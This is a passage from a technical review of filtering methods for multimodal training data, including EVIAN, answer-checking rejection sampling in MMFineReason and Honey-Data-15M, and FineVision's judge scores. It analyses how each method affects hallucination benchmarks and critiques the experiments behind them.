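| BLIP-2 | 77.38 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, single score | 78.30 | 66.34 |
| EVIAN | 79.87 | 70.20 |

EVIAN did best on both measures. On POPE, it beat the random selection by 4.4 points and the full data by 1.7. The selection based on a single score from the same 7B model was 1.6 points behind EVIAN on POPE, so most of the gain over a random selection didn't require separate scores.

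CLIPScore, ALBEF, BLIP and SCALE all raised the average but did worse than random selection on POPE. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen any of them over random selection and missed that the student was worse at recognising which objects were present. Jia and colleagues argue that similarity filters miss factual and logical errors. This may explain why EVIAN did better on the general tests, but it doesn't explain why the other filters did worse than random selection on a test about objects.

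A change in the mix of data is a more likely cause. A similarity filter may remove the examples that teach a model to say that something is missing, because the answer "no" to a question about an absent object matches the image much less closely than a caption that names the main objects. This is speculation, since the paper doesn't describe what each method selected, but it would also fit the drop in the CRPE score in the SCALE experiments.

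The small differences should be treated with caution because the paper gives only one result per method and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. It also doesn't specify whether the POPE figures are accuracy or F1, or give scores for the model before fine-tuning. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) lists the released Qwen2-VL-2B at 1,872 on MME and 74.9 on MMBench, while the EVIAN student scored 1,877 and 64.6. If Jia and colleagues started from the released version, fine-tuning on even the best selection made the model considerably worse on MMBench, and the filter mainly reduced the size of the drop.

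### Removing scores and changing their weights

Jia and colleagues repeated the selection without some of the scores, without the splitting step, and with one score weighted at 60% and the other two at 20% each.

| Selection | MMBench | POPE | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIAN, equal weights | 64.63 | 79.87 | 70.20 |
| Without splitting | 64.01 | 76.93 | 67.93 |
| Without logic | 34.25 | 78.45 | 57.27 |
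| Without facts | 61.10 | 75.77 | 64.21 |
| Image consistency only | 56.05 | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| 60% image consistency | 61.09 | 77.76 | 67.45 |
| 60% logic | 63.73 | 75.81 | 68.28 |
| 60% facts | 59.95 | 75.74 | 65.99 |

Removing the logic score cut the student model's average by nearly 13 points, and Jia and colleagues conclude that logical coherence matters most. They argue that without this score, the filter tends to select responses that are factually correct and match the image but contain poor reasoning, and that these confuse the student. However, selecting on image consistency alone also ignores logic, and the student trained that way averaged 8 points higher than the one trained without the logic score.

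The largest falls were on four multiple-choice tests, and MMBench alone accounts for almost 40% of the total fall. The student model may have had trouble with the answer format. Ranking by facts and image consistency probably favours descriptions full of background knowledge, which give little practice at choosing between options.

An inherited bias could have a similar effect. *Data Selection Matters* (Yang, Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that existing selection methods tend to pass on biases in the data, including position bias, where a model's choice depends on the order of the options. We can't be certain of either explanation without knowing what the filter selected. The logic score seems to matter much less for hallucination, since removing it lowered the POPE score by only 1.4 points.

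Filtering by image consistency alone gave the lowest POPE result, 68.56, although it is the only score that checks a description against the image. According to Jia and colleagues, it lets subtle hallucinations through unless logic and factual checks support it. But if a plain description mentions a dog that isn't in the image, a logic or fact check can't catch the error.

Ties are a more likely explanation. The judge is instructed to give 5 to every fully supported description, and short answers reach 5 easily because omissions don't count. Responses with planted factual or logical errors can also get 5, because EVIAN has already removed those parts from the visual summary. If far more than 10,000 pairs had the top score, the choice between them depended on a tie-breaking rule that the paper doesn't describe, which could have been as arbitrary as their order in the file. Adding three scores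 produces 13 possible totals instead of 5, so part of EVIAN's advantage may come from fewer ties.

The student may also have learned to say "yes" too often, since 68.56 is close to the F1 score of a model that always says "yes". This bias can appear without any change in what a model has learned. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) reports that when the instruction appeared inside the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 99% of the time on POPE and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.0%. A "yes" bias could explain the student's result only if 68.56 is an F1 score, and it fits poorly with the student's score of 1,807 on MME, which also uses yes-or-no questions.

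Giving image consistency more weight reduces the effect of the default scores. In the car park example, the faithful description scores higher than the one with the red SUV once image consistency counts for more than half of the total. At 60%, the faithful description scores 3.8 (0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2) and the other scores 3.2. But in the tests with different weights, this weighting lowered POPE from 79.87 to 77.76, so the flaw in the scoring rules may matter less in practice than the example suggests.

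All three changes in weighting lowered the POPE score by 2 to 4 points. Equal weights may be the best choice, or POPE scores may vary by a few points between selections of 10,000 pairs, and the equal-weight result may have been partly luck. In the second case, EVIAN's 1.6-point lead over the single score could be due to chance. Repeating the training on several selections would help distinguish the two explanations.

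### A student from another family

The judge and the student both come from the Qwen family, so the filter might simply select data that suits Qwen models. To test this, Jia and colleagues trained InternVL2-2B on three of the selections.

| Training data | MMBench | POPE | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10,000 | 38.57 | 87.18 | 62.94 |
| BLIP-2 | 69.45 | 87.10 | 75.68 |
| EVIAN | 70.96 | 87.37 | 76.82 |

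EVIAN again had the highest average, so its selection is useful beyond Qwen models. But the lower hallucination seen with Qwen2-VL-2B did not carry over to this student. EVIAN's advantage on POPE almost disappeared, with the three students within 0.3 points of each other and all slightly below the 88.3 that *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* lists for the released model.

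The random selection led to a very low MMBench score here, but not with the Qwen student, which scored 53.53. Similar data can therefore have very different effects on multiple-choice results, which is another reason not to assume that bad logic caused the fall to 34.25.

### Data without planted errors

In the main experiment, five-sixths of the responses contained planted errors. That is probably far more than in most real datasets and gives any good filter an unusually large advantage. The most useful test for a developer is therefore in an appendix, where Jia and colleagues compare EVIAN's 10,000 pairs with all 300,000 original pairs, without the planted errors.

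| Test | 300,000 original pairs | EVIAN, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MME | 1,715.03 | 1,876.89 |
| MMBench | 67.34 | 64.63 |
| SEEDBench | 64.16 | 63.59 |
| ScienceQA | 72.87 | 71.15 |
| A-OKVQA | 75.11 | 74.93 |
| POPE | 79.68 | 79.87 |
| Average | 70.07 | 70.20 |

The difference on POPE is 0.19 points, far too small to show that EVIAN reduced hallucination. The original data did better on four of the six tests. EVIAN's overall average is slightly higher only because of MME, and the original data averages one point higher across the other five tests.

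Matching the full dataset's results with a thirtieth of the pairs could still save a lot of training. But the appendix doesn't include a comparison with training on 10,000 randomly chosen original pairs, which might have done almost as well. In the SCALE experiments, a random tenth of the data came within 1.3 points of the full set on average.

It is also unclear whether EVIAN made a new selection for this test, because its six scores match those from the corrupted data to the last decimal place. If Jia and colleagues reused the earlier student, the appendix compares a selection from corrupted data with the full original data. Performing as well as the full original data would then be a good result for a filter that started with so many errors, but it wouldn't show how EVIAN performs on ordinary data.

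The results for the two full datasets also show that POPE responds little to many kinds of error. Training on the corrupted pairs instead of the originals lowered the average score by 6.3 points but the POPE score by only 1.5. Many of the planted errors were factual or logical, and only one of the five types of visual error adds an object that isn't there. POPE can't measure whether a student repeats false facts, and Jia and colleagues didn't report CHAIR or a similar test.

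### Computing cost

EVIAN needs three calls to the large text model for each pair, followed by separate scoring prompts for the 7B judge. Processing 300,000 pairs took nearly 28 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, or about 2.7 processor-seconds per pair. At that rate, the 12.3 million rewritten pairs in MAmmoTH-VL would take the same eight processors about 48 days. SCALE also requires a lot of computing. Xu and colleagues used 60 A100 processors to score 500,000 pairs, though they don't report how long it took.

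## Reasoning datasets: checking the final answer against a known one

EVIAN scores each response without a correct answer to compare it with. Many datasets of mathematics, science and multiple-choice questions include correct answers, which allows a simpler filter called rejection sampling. A model writes out its reasoning (the trace) and a final answer, a program extracts that answer, and the filter keeps the response only if the answer matches the one in the dataset (the reference). The student model then learns to reproduce the whole response, including the trace, although the filter checked only the final answer.

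### How MMFineReason lost a quarter of its traces

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MMFineReason*, had a large open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, write traces for questions from 22 public collections, most of them about mathematics. They then filtered the traces in four ways:

- Format: a trace must mark where the reasoning and the answer begin and end, and contain at least 100 words.
- Repetition: no sequence of 50 words may occur three or more times. Lin and colleagues deleted such traces or generated new ones.
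- Answer: a model compares the final answer with the reference and returns "Equivalent" or "Different".
- Difficulty: a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, tries each question four times, and its results define two smaller, harder subsets.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | | 2,372,320 |
| Wrong length | 1,806 | 2,370,514 |
| Wrong format | 84,484 | 2,286,030 |
| Answer differs from the reference | 475,143 | 1,810,887 |
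| Not explained | 39,961 | 1,770,926 |
| Subset: small model failed at least once | about 1,185,000 | 586,000 |
| Subset: small model failed all four times | about 1,648,000 | 123,000 |

The repetition check may account for the unexplained 39,961, but Lin and colleagues give no count for it. Some figures in the paper's text also don't match its counts. For example, the text gives the losses from format and length as 1.2%, but the counts give 3.6%.

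The answer check removed 20.8% of the traces that reached it. The model doing the check sees the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, but not the image. It can recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer, but it can't check whether the trace describes the image correctly.

### Qwen2.5-VL and Honey-Data-15M

The Qwen Team used rejection sampling as well as its trained scorers to filter data for Qwen2.5-VL. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, an intermediate version of the model answered questions in mathematics, coding and specialised visual subjects, and the team kept only responses that matched the reference answer. It also removed responses that mixed languages, ran too long or repeated themselves. The report doesn't give the number of responses removed at any step.

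*Bee* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used a more flexible check to build Honey-Data-15M, a dataset of about 15 million pairs, which was used to train Bee-8B. Qwen2.5-VL models expanded short answers into step-by-step ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B compared each new conclusion with the original response. The two had to match exactly for factual questions, but only had to share a theme and be consistent in meaning for descriptions and other open-ended tasks.

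When a response failed the check, Zhang, Ni and colleagues had a stronger proprietary model make a longer attempt, and they discarded the pair only if that attempt also failed. This should keep some difficult questions that would be lost after a single attempt, but they don't report how many pairs failed either time.

The original responses are not always reliable references. Honey-Data-15M includes about 471,000 pairs from a LLaVA-Instruct collection, and HalluciDoctor's audit pointed to frequent object errors in LLaVA's data. If an original description mentions a bird that isn't in the image, a new description that repeats the error would still be consistent with it.

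### A correct answer with false reasoning

Suppose a question about the car park photograph is how many bags are on the ground. The reference answer is 3, and all three bags are suitcases. A model writes this shortened trace: "Two suitcases stand behind the red SUV, next to a dog. A backpack leans against the wheel. Two plus one is three." Its final answer is 3.

The trace calls a black SUV red, mentions a dog that isn't there, and calls a suitcase a backpack. It still passes every check in MMFineReason's main filter, provided the full version has at least 100 words, because it has the right format, doesn't repeat itself, and gives the correct final answer of 3. None of the errors changed the number of bags. The student therefore learns to write "red" and "dog" for an image that supports neither.

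The filter would delete a trace that described the scene perfectly but miscounted the bags as four.

The filter also lets through lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a model can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, a quarter of the guesses will match the reference. The filter then keeps 70% of the traces, and one in seven of those contains a guessed answer.

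### How often this happens

Models can often reach the right answer without any written reasoning. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 32.1% of 1,000 sampled questions without first describing the image or reasoning about it. On questions like these, a correct answer is weak evidence that the written reasoning is true.

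In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measured false steps in the traces themselves. They had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the sentences that describe the image and judge whether each was accurate. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, 8.4% of these sentences were false in traces from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. If errors were independent, a trace with ten such sentences would have a 58% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in harder traces, which would make the actual chance lower.

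The 8.4% figure covers traces with both right and wrong answers, and ThinkLite-VL scored only 35% on the test, so the figure doesn't show how many false traces would pass an answer check. But Uppaal and colleagues found only a weak link between a correct final answer and accurate reasoning, and give examples of correct answers that followed from false descriptions.

*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports a stronger link. When the reasoning contained a hallucination, most answers did too, although a non-negligible share did not. Accurate reasoning almost always led to an answer without hallucinations. The type of answer may explain part of the difference. Long answers can repeat objects invented in the reasoning, which a single letter can't do, so checking the answer probably reveals the least about the reasoning on multiple-choice questions.

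### Checking the intermediate steps

The Qwen Team also used rules and models to check whether Qwen2.5-VL's intermediate steps interpreted the image correctly. The team doesn't describe these checks in detail, and it acknowledges that getting the reasoning to match the image is still a challenge.

*ProSR* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) filtered reasoning traces for questions about spatial relations. A trace had to reach the right answer, and at least 4% of its words had to be spatial expressions such as "left", "behind" or "clockwise". With further limits on length and repetition, the filter kept 39% to 51% of the traces, depending on the source. The 4% rule doesn't check whether spatial statements are true, so "a dog sits to the left of the suitcases" would help a trace pass even if it were false.

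*UniVLR* (2026) tests whether a reasoning trace is useful by giving the question, image and visual reasoning steps to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and discarding the example if the model still answers incorrectly. This can catch reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, but a strong model could ignore an error in the steps and still answer correctly, in which case the filter keeps the flawed example.

*VGR* (2025) checks the image regions that a trace cites as evidence. It also repairs some inaccurate responses by replacing the final answer with the reference answer and, for open-ended tasks, revising the reasoning to match it. This keeps pairs that would otherwise be discarded, but it may produce a plausible argument for an answer the model didn't reach.

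The most direct approach is to have a model compare the whole trace with the image. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses a critic to score whether the image supports the intermediate steps, and *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) checks traces for wrong objects, wrong attributes and counting errors. Either method could catch the mistake about the dog if the judge is accurate enough.

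In *HalluScope*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark the exact words that are false. The average F1 on the MHALO benchmark was 64 out of 100, so such a model would still miss many errors or flag correct text. The training data may also leave some hallucinations unmarked. Gemini-3-Pro marked the existing hallucinations in responses with a wrong final answer, but inserted new ones into responses with a right answer. If one of the latter already mentioned a dog that wasn't in the image, the labels could have treated the dog as correct.

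Uppaal and colleagues had much better results with a stronger judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified false sentences with an F1 of 97.8, compared with 30.8 when ThinkLite-VL judged its own sentences. But the labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a closely related model, so the 97.8 partly measures agreement between two similar judges. Claude 4 Sonnet's faithfulness ratings correlated only 0.69 with human ratings.

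Uppaal and colleagues also used the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to repair traces while ThinkLite-VL was generating them. Whenever the judge flagged a sentence, ThinkLite-VL regenerated it and continued from there. This lowered the share of false sentences on MMVP from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. They did not train a student model on the repaired traces.

### What the answer check removes

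A question drops out of the dataset if the model never reaches the reference answer. In MMFineReason, 96% of the traces from ScienceQA passed the answer check, compared with 39% of those from Raven and 36% of those from VisualSphinx, two collections of abstract visual puzzles. Puzzles and games fell from 6.5% of the data to 4.7%.

Generating several traces per question reduces this loss. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight traces per question and kept those that passed an answer check. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 30% chance of keeping the question in the dataset, and eight attempts have a 94% chance. But eight random guesses at a four-option question also have a 90% chance of including the right letter.

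Going from one sample to eight raised the student's average on three mathematics tests from 50.5 to 55.2. Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit the greater variety of answers, but the student also had far more training data. More sampling doesn't help if a model keeps making the same mistake, as *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found on some text-only mathematics problems.

When a reference is wrong, the filter rejects correct responses and keeps responses that repeat the error. In an example from *Metis-SPECS* (2025), the reference was 3 but the correct answer was 4. The model's reasoning reached 4, but its final answer was 3, possibly because earlier training had rewarded it for matching the wrong reference. An answer check would keep this response and reject one that correctly answered 4.

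Qi and Wang found many wrong stored answers, so some of MMFineReason's 475,143 rejected traces may well be correct. Lin and colleagues don't report checking the rejected traces by hand.

A developer can test the reference answers before relying on them. *DeepSketcher* (2025) had three models answer every question twice and kept a question-answer pair if at least one of the six answers matched the reference. This lenient rule keeps hard questions that the models usually get wrong, but it also keeps a wrong reference if any model makes the same mistake once.

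Open-ended descriptions have no single correct answer, so they need either a looser comparison, as in Honey-Data-15M, or a judge that works without a reference. MMFineReason contains few such descriptions. Only about 29,000 of its images, less than 2%, are photographs or other natural images, mainly because Lin and colleagues chose sources with diagrams and mathematical problems. The dataset therefore has few examples that train a student model to describe everyday scenes, the task on which CHAIR measures hallucination.

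### Does the check reduce hallucination?

The papers on MMFineReason, Honey-Data-15M and Qwen2.5-VL don't isolate the effect of the answer check. Isolating it would require training one student model on traces that passed and another on the same number of unchecked traces. OpenDataArena, which publishes MMFineReason, has also released a version with 2.29 million traces, about the number that existed before the answer check, so researchers could run this experiment.

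For Honey-Data-15M, Zhang, Ni and colleagues compared three training sets. The best results came from 960,000 filtered pairs with the new step-by-step responses, followed by the same pairs with their original responses, and then by 1.2 million raw pairs. This shows that the new responses helped, but none of the sets included the responses that had failed verification.

Three other works tested related filters. Higher scores are better, and each row uses different benchmarks.

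| Work | Filter tested | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProSR* | Enough spatial expressions in the trace | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| *Metis-SPECS* | Final answer agrees with the reasoning | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| *daVinci-Agency* | Rejection sampling for agent tasks | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The largest gain is from *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which trained a text-only model on 1,181 records of multi-step tasks in each condition. The two multimodal comparisons show gains of about two points each, and their filters check more than the final answer. None of the three comparisons uses a hallucination test.

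MMFineReason's 14 benchmarks don't include a dedicated hallucination test either. Zhang, Ni and colleagues do report two for Bee-8B, with mixed results.

| Model | HallusionBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bee-8B after SFT | 59.8 | 84.0 |
| Bee-8B after reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.9 | 86.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.5 | 88.7 |
| Keye-VL-8B | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 31.6 | 88.4 |
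| Molmo-7B-D | 46.4 | 89.0 |

Bee-8B did better than every model except Keye-VL-8B on HallusionBench, but its two versions had the lowest POPE scores in the table. Training on long reasoning may help with HallusionBench's questions about charts and illusions without making a model better at recognising which objects are present. But the models differ in their language models, vision encoders and training data, so neither result can be attributed to the answer check.

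## FineVision: when removing low-scored data made models worse

When there is no known answer to check against, a developer has to rely on a judge's scores. In 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, scored all 24.3 million samples in its FineVision dataset this way and trained small models on the high-scoring parts. On average, none of these models did better than one trained on the whole dataset.

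### 89 million scored turns

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public sources into 185 subsets. Each sample is a conversation, usually about one image, and each turn is a question with its answer, equivalent to one instruction-response pair. The dataset has 17.3 million images and 88.9 million turns. About 39% of the turns concern charts and tables, because one image can support many questions. PlotQA alone supplies 20 million turns from 157,000 charts. About a third of the samples are text only.

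The team used Claude to help convert each source into conversations, and people reviewed the conversion scripts and samples of the output. The reviewers checked that the conversion preserved the original annotations, so an annotation that was already false would usually have survived. The sources include LLaVA-Instruct, where HalluciDoctor's audit pointed to frequent object errors.

Two models then scored the turns from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B, which reads only text, gave the first two scores, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct gave the other two:

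- **Formatting:** whether the text is clean, grammatical and well structured.
- **Relevance:** how directly and completely the answer responds to the question.
- **Visual dependency:** how much the question depends on visual information.
- **Image-question correspondence:** whether the image contains what someone would need to answer the question.

The post that announced the dataset, Hugging Face's *FineVision* (2025), gives the percentage of turns at each score.

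| Axis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 77.5 | 20.3 |
| Relevance | 2.9 | 0.5 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 65.4 |
| Visual dependency | 11.0 | 20.4 | 2.6 | 24.2 | 41.8 |
| Image-question correspondence | 8.1 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 26.8 | 44.1 |

The same threshold keeps very different amounts of data on the four axes. A threshold of 4 keeps 98% of turns when applied to formatting scores but only 66% when applied to visual dependency scores. Raising the formatting threshold to 5 keeps only 20%, because the judge gave most turns a 4 for formatting.

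### Training on the high scorers

The student model combined a small language model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, with a vision encoder and had 460 million parameters in total. Each training run lasted 20,000 steps, or about 20 hours on 32 H100 processors. The team tested the student on 11 benchmarks every 1,000 steps. Five (ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA, OCRBench and TextVQA) depend heavily on reading text or charts. The other six cover diagrams, science, university subjects and general perception.

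Some models trained only on turns that reached a threshold on one axis, and others only on turns that reached it on all four. A threshold of 1, which keeps everything, did best on average in both sets of experiments. With the two visual scores, performance fell at each step as the threshold rose from 1 to 5, and Hugging Face reports almost the same order for the other filters. If the threshold made no difference, five models would rank in that exact order only once in 120 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

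It is harder to tell how much worse the filtered students were. The post compares average ranks, and a student can rank last while scoring only a fraction of a point below the best one. The paper also plots benchmark averages, but its text doesn't give the size of the losses. Wiedmann and colleagues are more cautious than the post, reporting that filtering "generally did not improve model performance". Some of the differences must also be noise, because a formatting threshold of 2 removes only 0.5% of turns, which should hardly affect the student.

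The team also tried filtering at the end of training, when developers often switch to a smaller set of better data. They trained a student on the full dataset for 20,000 steps, then for another 20,000 on either the full dataset or a filtered subset. The full dataset again gave the best result.

Every student trained for the same number of steps, so a stricter filter also meant repeating the remaining data more often. One pass through the full dataset takes about 12,000 steps, so the unfiltered student went through it about 1.7 times. If turns are of similar length, one pass through the one-fifth of the data that scores 5 for formatting takes about 2,400 steps, so a student would go through it about eight times.

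*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) examined this problem for models such as CLIP. It found that developers should filter less when they train for more passes over the data, because a model gains almost nothing from good data it has already seen many times. In some settings, aggressively filtered web data gave worse results than unfiltered data.

Even random scores could have produced the observed order, because each stricter threshold would leave a smaller sample for the student to repeat more often. Comparing a student trained on a random fifth of FineVision with the one trained on the top-scoring fifth would help separate the effect of the scores from the effect of repetition. Neither the post nor the paper describes such a comparison.

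### Skills that fall below the threshold

The scores also vary with the type of task. The table summarises what Wiedmann and colleagues found for five of FineVision's nine categories.

| Category | Tends to score lower on |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | All four axes |
| Naive OCR (copying out text in an image) | Formatting, relevance and correspondence |
| Charts and tables | Visual dependency |
| Captioning | Correspondence |
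| General questions about images | Correspondence |

A uniform threshold therefore removes some skills much faster than others. Mathematics is especially at risk because it has only about 1.7 million turns, less than 2% of the total. Deleting 80% of them would lower the overall retention rate by just 1.5 points, so a developer who looked only at that rate would probably miss the loss.

Requiring a high score on every axis makes the problem worse. The two visual scores tend to move in opposite directions across datasets. If the scores were independent, about 47% of turns would reach 4 on both (66.0% × 70.9%). The true share is probably lower, but it can't be below about 37%. Chart data tends to fail on one visual axis and caption data on the other, even when nothing is wrong with the answers.

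Text-only samples have no visual scores in a subset published on Hugging Face with scores in FineVision's format. A filter that treated a missing score as a failure would delete a third of FineVision's samples. The descriptions of the experiments don't specify how the visual filters handled text-only samples.

A developer could avoid much of this by ranking turns within each category, similar to how the Qwen Team adapts its filters to each domain. A mathematics question would then be ranked only against other mathematics questions. This wouldn't help if the judge also scored the harder questions within a category too low.

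### Two measures of breadth

Hugging Face attributes the result partly to lost diversity. To compare the visual diversity of datasets, Wiedmann and colleagues used SSCD, a model for detecting copied images, which represents each image as a list of numbers. They then calculated how much these lists vary in each direction. The variation along direction i is λᵢ, an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and its share of the total is pᵢ. Two measures summarise the result:

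- Effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)
- Participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² ÷ Σ λᵢ²

If images vary in only four directions and each accounts for a quarter of the variation, both measures equal 4. If one direction accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the effective rank falls to 2.6 and the participation ratio to 1.9. The participation ratio falls further because it squares each direction's share, which gives more weight to the largest. A dataset that covers many animal species but consists mostly of cats and dogs could therefore have a high effective rank and a low participation ratio.

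The table compares FineVision with three earlier collections. Accuracy is the average over the 11 benchmarks for the same 460-million-parameter student.

| Dataset | Images | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 267.9 | 87.1 | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 324.1 | 129.2 | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 359.7 | 152.7 | 44.6 |
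| FineVision | 17.3 million | 359.2 | 182.5 | 49.6 |

Accuracy rises with the participation ratio. The Cauldron also did better than LLaVA-OneVision with fewer images, so the number of images doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. FineVision kept its lead after the team removed images that closely resembled those in the benchmarks. But the table compares only four datasets, which also differ in their tasks and amount of text, so it is weak evidence that visual diversity caused the improvement.

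These measures are also computed only from images, so replacing every answer in FineVision with a false one would change neither. A filter can remove most of the questions about an image without changing either measure, as long as one turn keeps the image in the dataset. Wiedmann and colleagues report the measures for whole datasets but not for the filtered versions, so we don't know how much visual diversity the filters removed.

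### Testing the three explanations

Hugging Face offers three possible reasons why filtering didn't help. One is that losing examples does more harm than keeping poor ones when a dataset is large and training is long enough. An experiment gives this some support. Removing the multilingual subsets, which were mainly Chinese, made the student slightly worse, even though its language model had learned only English.

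However, keeping the multilingual subsets helped only after the first full pass through the data. Repetition could also explain this, because without those subsets the dataset is smaller and the student starts repeating examples sooner. The experiment can't separate the value of other languages from the value of having more new examples.

There is other evidence that filtering can reduce coverage in ways an average score doesn't show. Wiedmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues, who found that restricting web data to English raised scores on Western-centric benchmarks but weakened the model's cultural understanding and its performance for poorer groups.

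Another possible reason is that the sources were already curated, leaving little for a quality filter to improve. Several subsets, including those from Vision-FLAN and VisualWebInstruct, are labelled as filtered versions. This explanation is convincing for formatting, where only 2.3% of turns scored below 4. It is less convincing for accuracy, because even a curated source such as LLaVA-Instruct can contain many hallucinations, and none of FineVision's four scores would identify them.

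Hugging Face also suggests that its judges may have been too weak, since scoring 88.9 million turns forced a compromise between quality and cost. Some scores in the published subset are hard to defend. In eight of its examples, the task is to convert an image of a formula into LaTeX. Five of these have a correspondence score of 1, which the scoring prompt defines as an image that is blank, corrupted or unrelated to the question. Two others have a score of 3, and one has a score of 5.

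Another example asks for a description of an image, and the response, which describes a sandwich on a white plate, has a correspondence score of 3. Almost any intact image contains enough to describe it, so the low score looks like a problem with the judge or the prompt. A threshold of 4 would delete this pair whether or not the description was accurate. These examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they fit the low correspondence scores that Wiedmann and colleagues report for captioning and plain text-reading.

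Weak judges and lost diversity could easily have acted together. If the scores contain little information about quality, a filter removes good examples almost as often as bad ones, and the student model trains on less varied data that is no cleaner. This seems the most plausible explanation of the results, but confirming it would require a control that removes examples at random.

The later paper draws a narrower conclusion than the post. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude only that their own scores are not good filters, and they note that other teams have reported gains from more targeted methods, such as choosing examples by difficulty.

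### Why a false answer can get full marks

This experiment shows little about filtering for truth because no score comes from comparing the answer with the image. The relevance judge receives the question and the answer but not the image, and the prompts for the two visual scores contain the question but not the answer.

Suppose the question about the car park photograph is "What colour is the SUV?" and the SUV is black. Three answers might receive the following scores, which are invented but plausible.

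| Answer | Formatting | Relevance | Visual dependency | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SUV is black. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The SUV is red. | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| black | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A filter that requires a 5 on every axis would keep the false answer and delete the short true one. A better judge couldn't fix this without different prompts. The two visual scores must be the same for all three answers, apart from random variation, because the judge receives the same image and question each time. The relevance judge receives only text, so it can't tell whether "red" or "black" is right.

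The scores may reflect some factual errors. The relevance prompt reserves a 5 for "accurate, relevant information", so Qwen3-32B could give a lower score to an answer that expands SUV as "standard urban van". But the prompt is mainly about whether an answer addresses the question, so a judge could still give a high score to a direct but false answer.

None of the 11 benchmarks is a dedicated hallucination test, and the team didn't report CHAIR or POPE, so the results don't directly show how filtering affected hallucination. Filtering could have made the student invent fewer objects in long descriptions, yet lowered its average score by removing chart and text-reading examples. It could also have made hallucinations more common by removing examples about small or unusual objects.

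MAmmoTH-VL's filter produced a better result under different conditions. Its judge compared each answer with the image, the data contained many faulty rewrites, and training on the filtered data didn't require repeating a small dataset.

The student's starting point may matter too. EVIAN did well with only 10,000 selected pairs, but its student had already learned to answer questions about images. FineVision's student started as a separate language model and vision encoder and had to learn to connect them from this dataset alone. Broad data is probably more valuable at that point. This can't fully explain why the filtered final stage failed, because that student had already trained for 20,000 steps.

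Hugging Face released the score of every turn, so a more direct experiment is possible. A team could add a score for whether the image supports the answer, remove the lowest-scoring turns within each category, and compare the resulting model with one trained after removing the same number of turns at random. Testing both models on long descriptions and general benchmarks would show whether the filter reduced hallucination and whether it weakened other skills.

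### Changing the mixture

Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) also found that the key to a good dataset was the proportions in which different data were mixed, rather than filtering. Their benchmark, *DataComp-VLM*, compares ways to prepare training data and covers 160 datasets, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to 52 tests. Mixtures with more instruction data improved faster with scale than those dominated by captions.

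An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Farina and colleagues' best mixture scored 63.6% on 33 tasks, 5.4 points more than when trained on FineVision. The larger models also gained more from mixing than from filtering, so the small size of the model used in the FineVision experiments is probably not the only reason for the FineVision result. But Farina and colleagues combined instruction data with captions, web documents and plain text, so their finding covers much more than the removal of false responses.

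In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) choose data in two steps rather than applying a uniform threshold. They first search for the best balance between broad capability categories. Within each category, they then score whole datasets for quality and difficulty and calculate how much of each to use, while also rewarding diversity. As a result, a small category such as mathematics doesn't compete directly with captions. They report that the resulting mixtures consistently beat ones based on rules of thumb.

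Scoring whole datasets is less useful for removing hallucinations. If a fifth of a dataset's responses are false, halving its share of the mixture removes half of the true responses along with half of the false ones, so the dataset's error rate stays at 20%. A developer would still need to check individual responses to lower it.

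## Filtering by what the student model can see and know

Many of the filters described so far look for false responses. Some researchers argue that true responses can also cause hallucination if they contain details the student model can't see or facts it never learned. If they are right, removing every false response would still leave harmful pairs in the training set, and developers would need to filter the data differently for each student model.

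### How a true response could teach a model to guess

The argument has four steps:

1. Some correct responses go beyond what the student can perceive or knows. The fire extinguisher in the car park photograph may be real but too small for the student to make out.
2. Training raises the probability of "fire extinguisher" anyway, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the student had any way of knowing it was there.
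3. Without visual evidence, the student can lower its loss only by memorising the pair or by guessing from the rest of the scene.
4. The student then makes similar guesses about new images.

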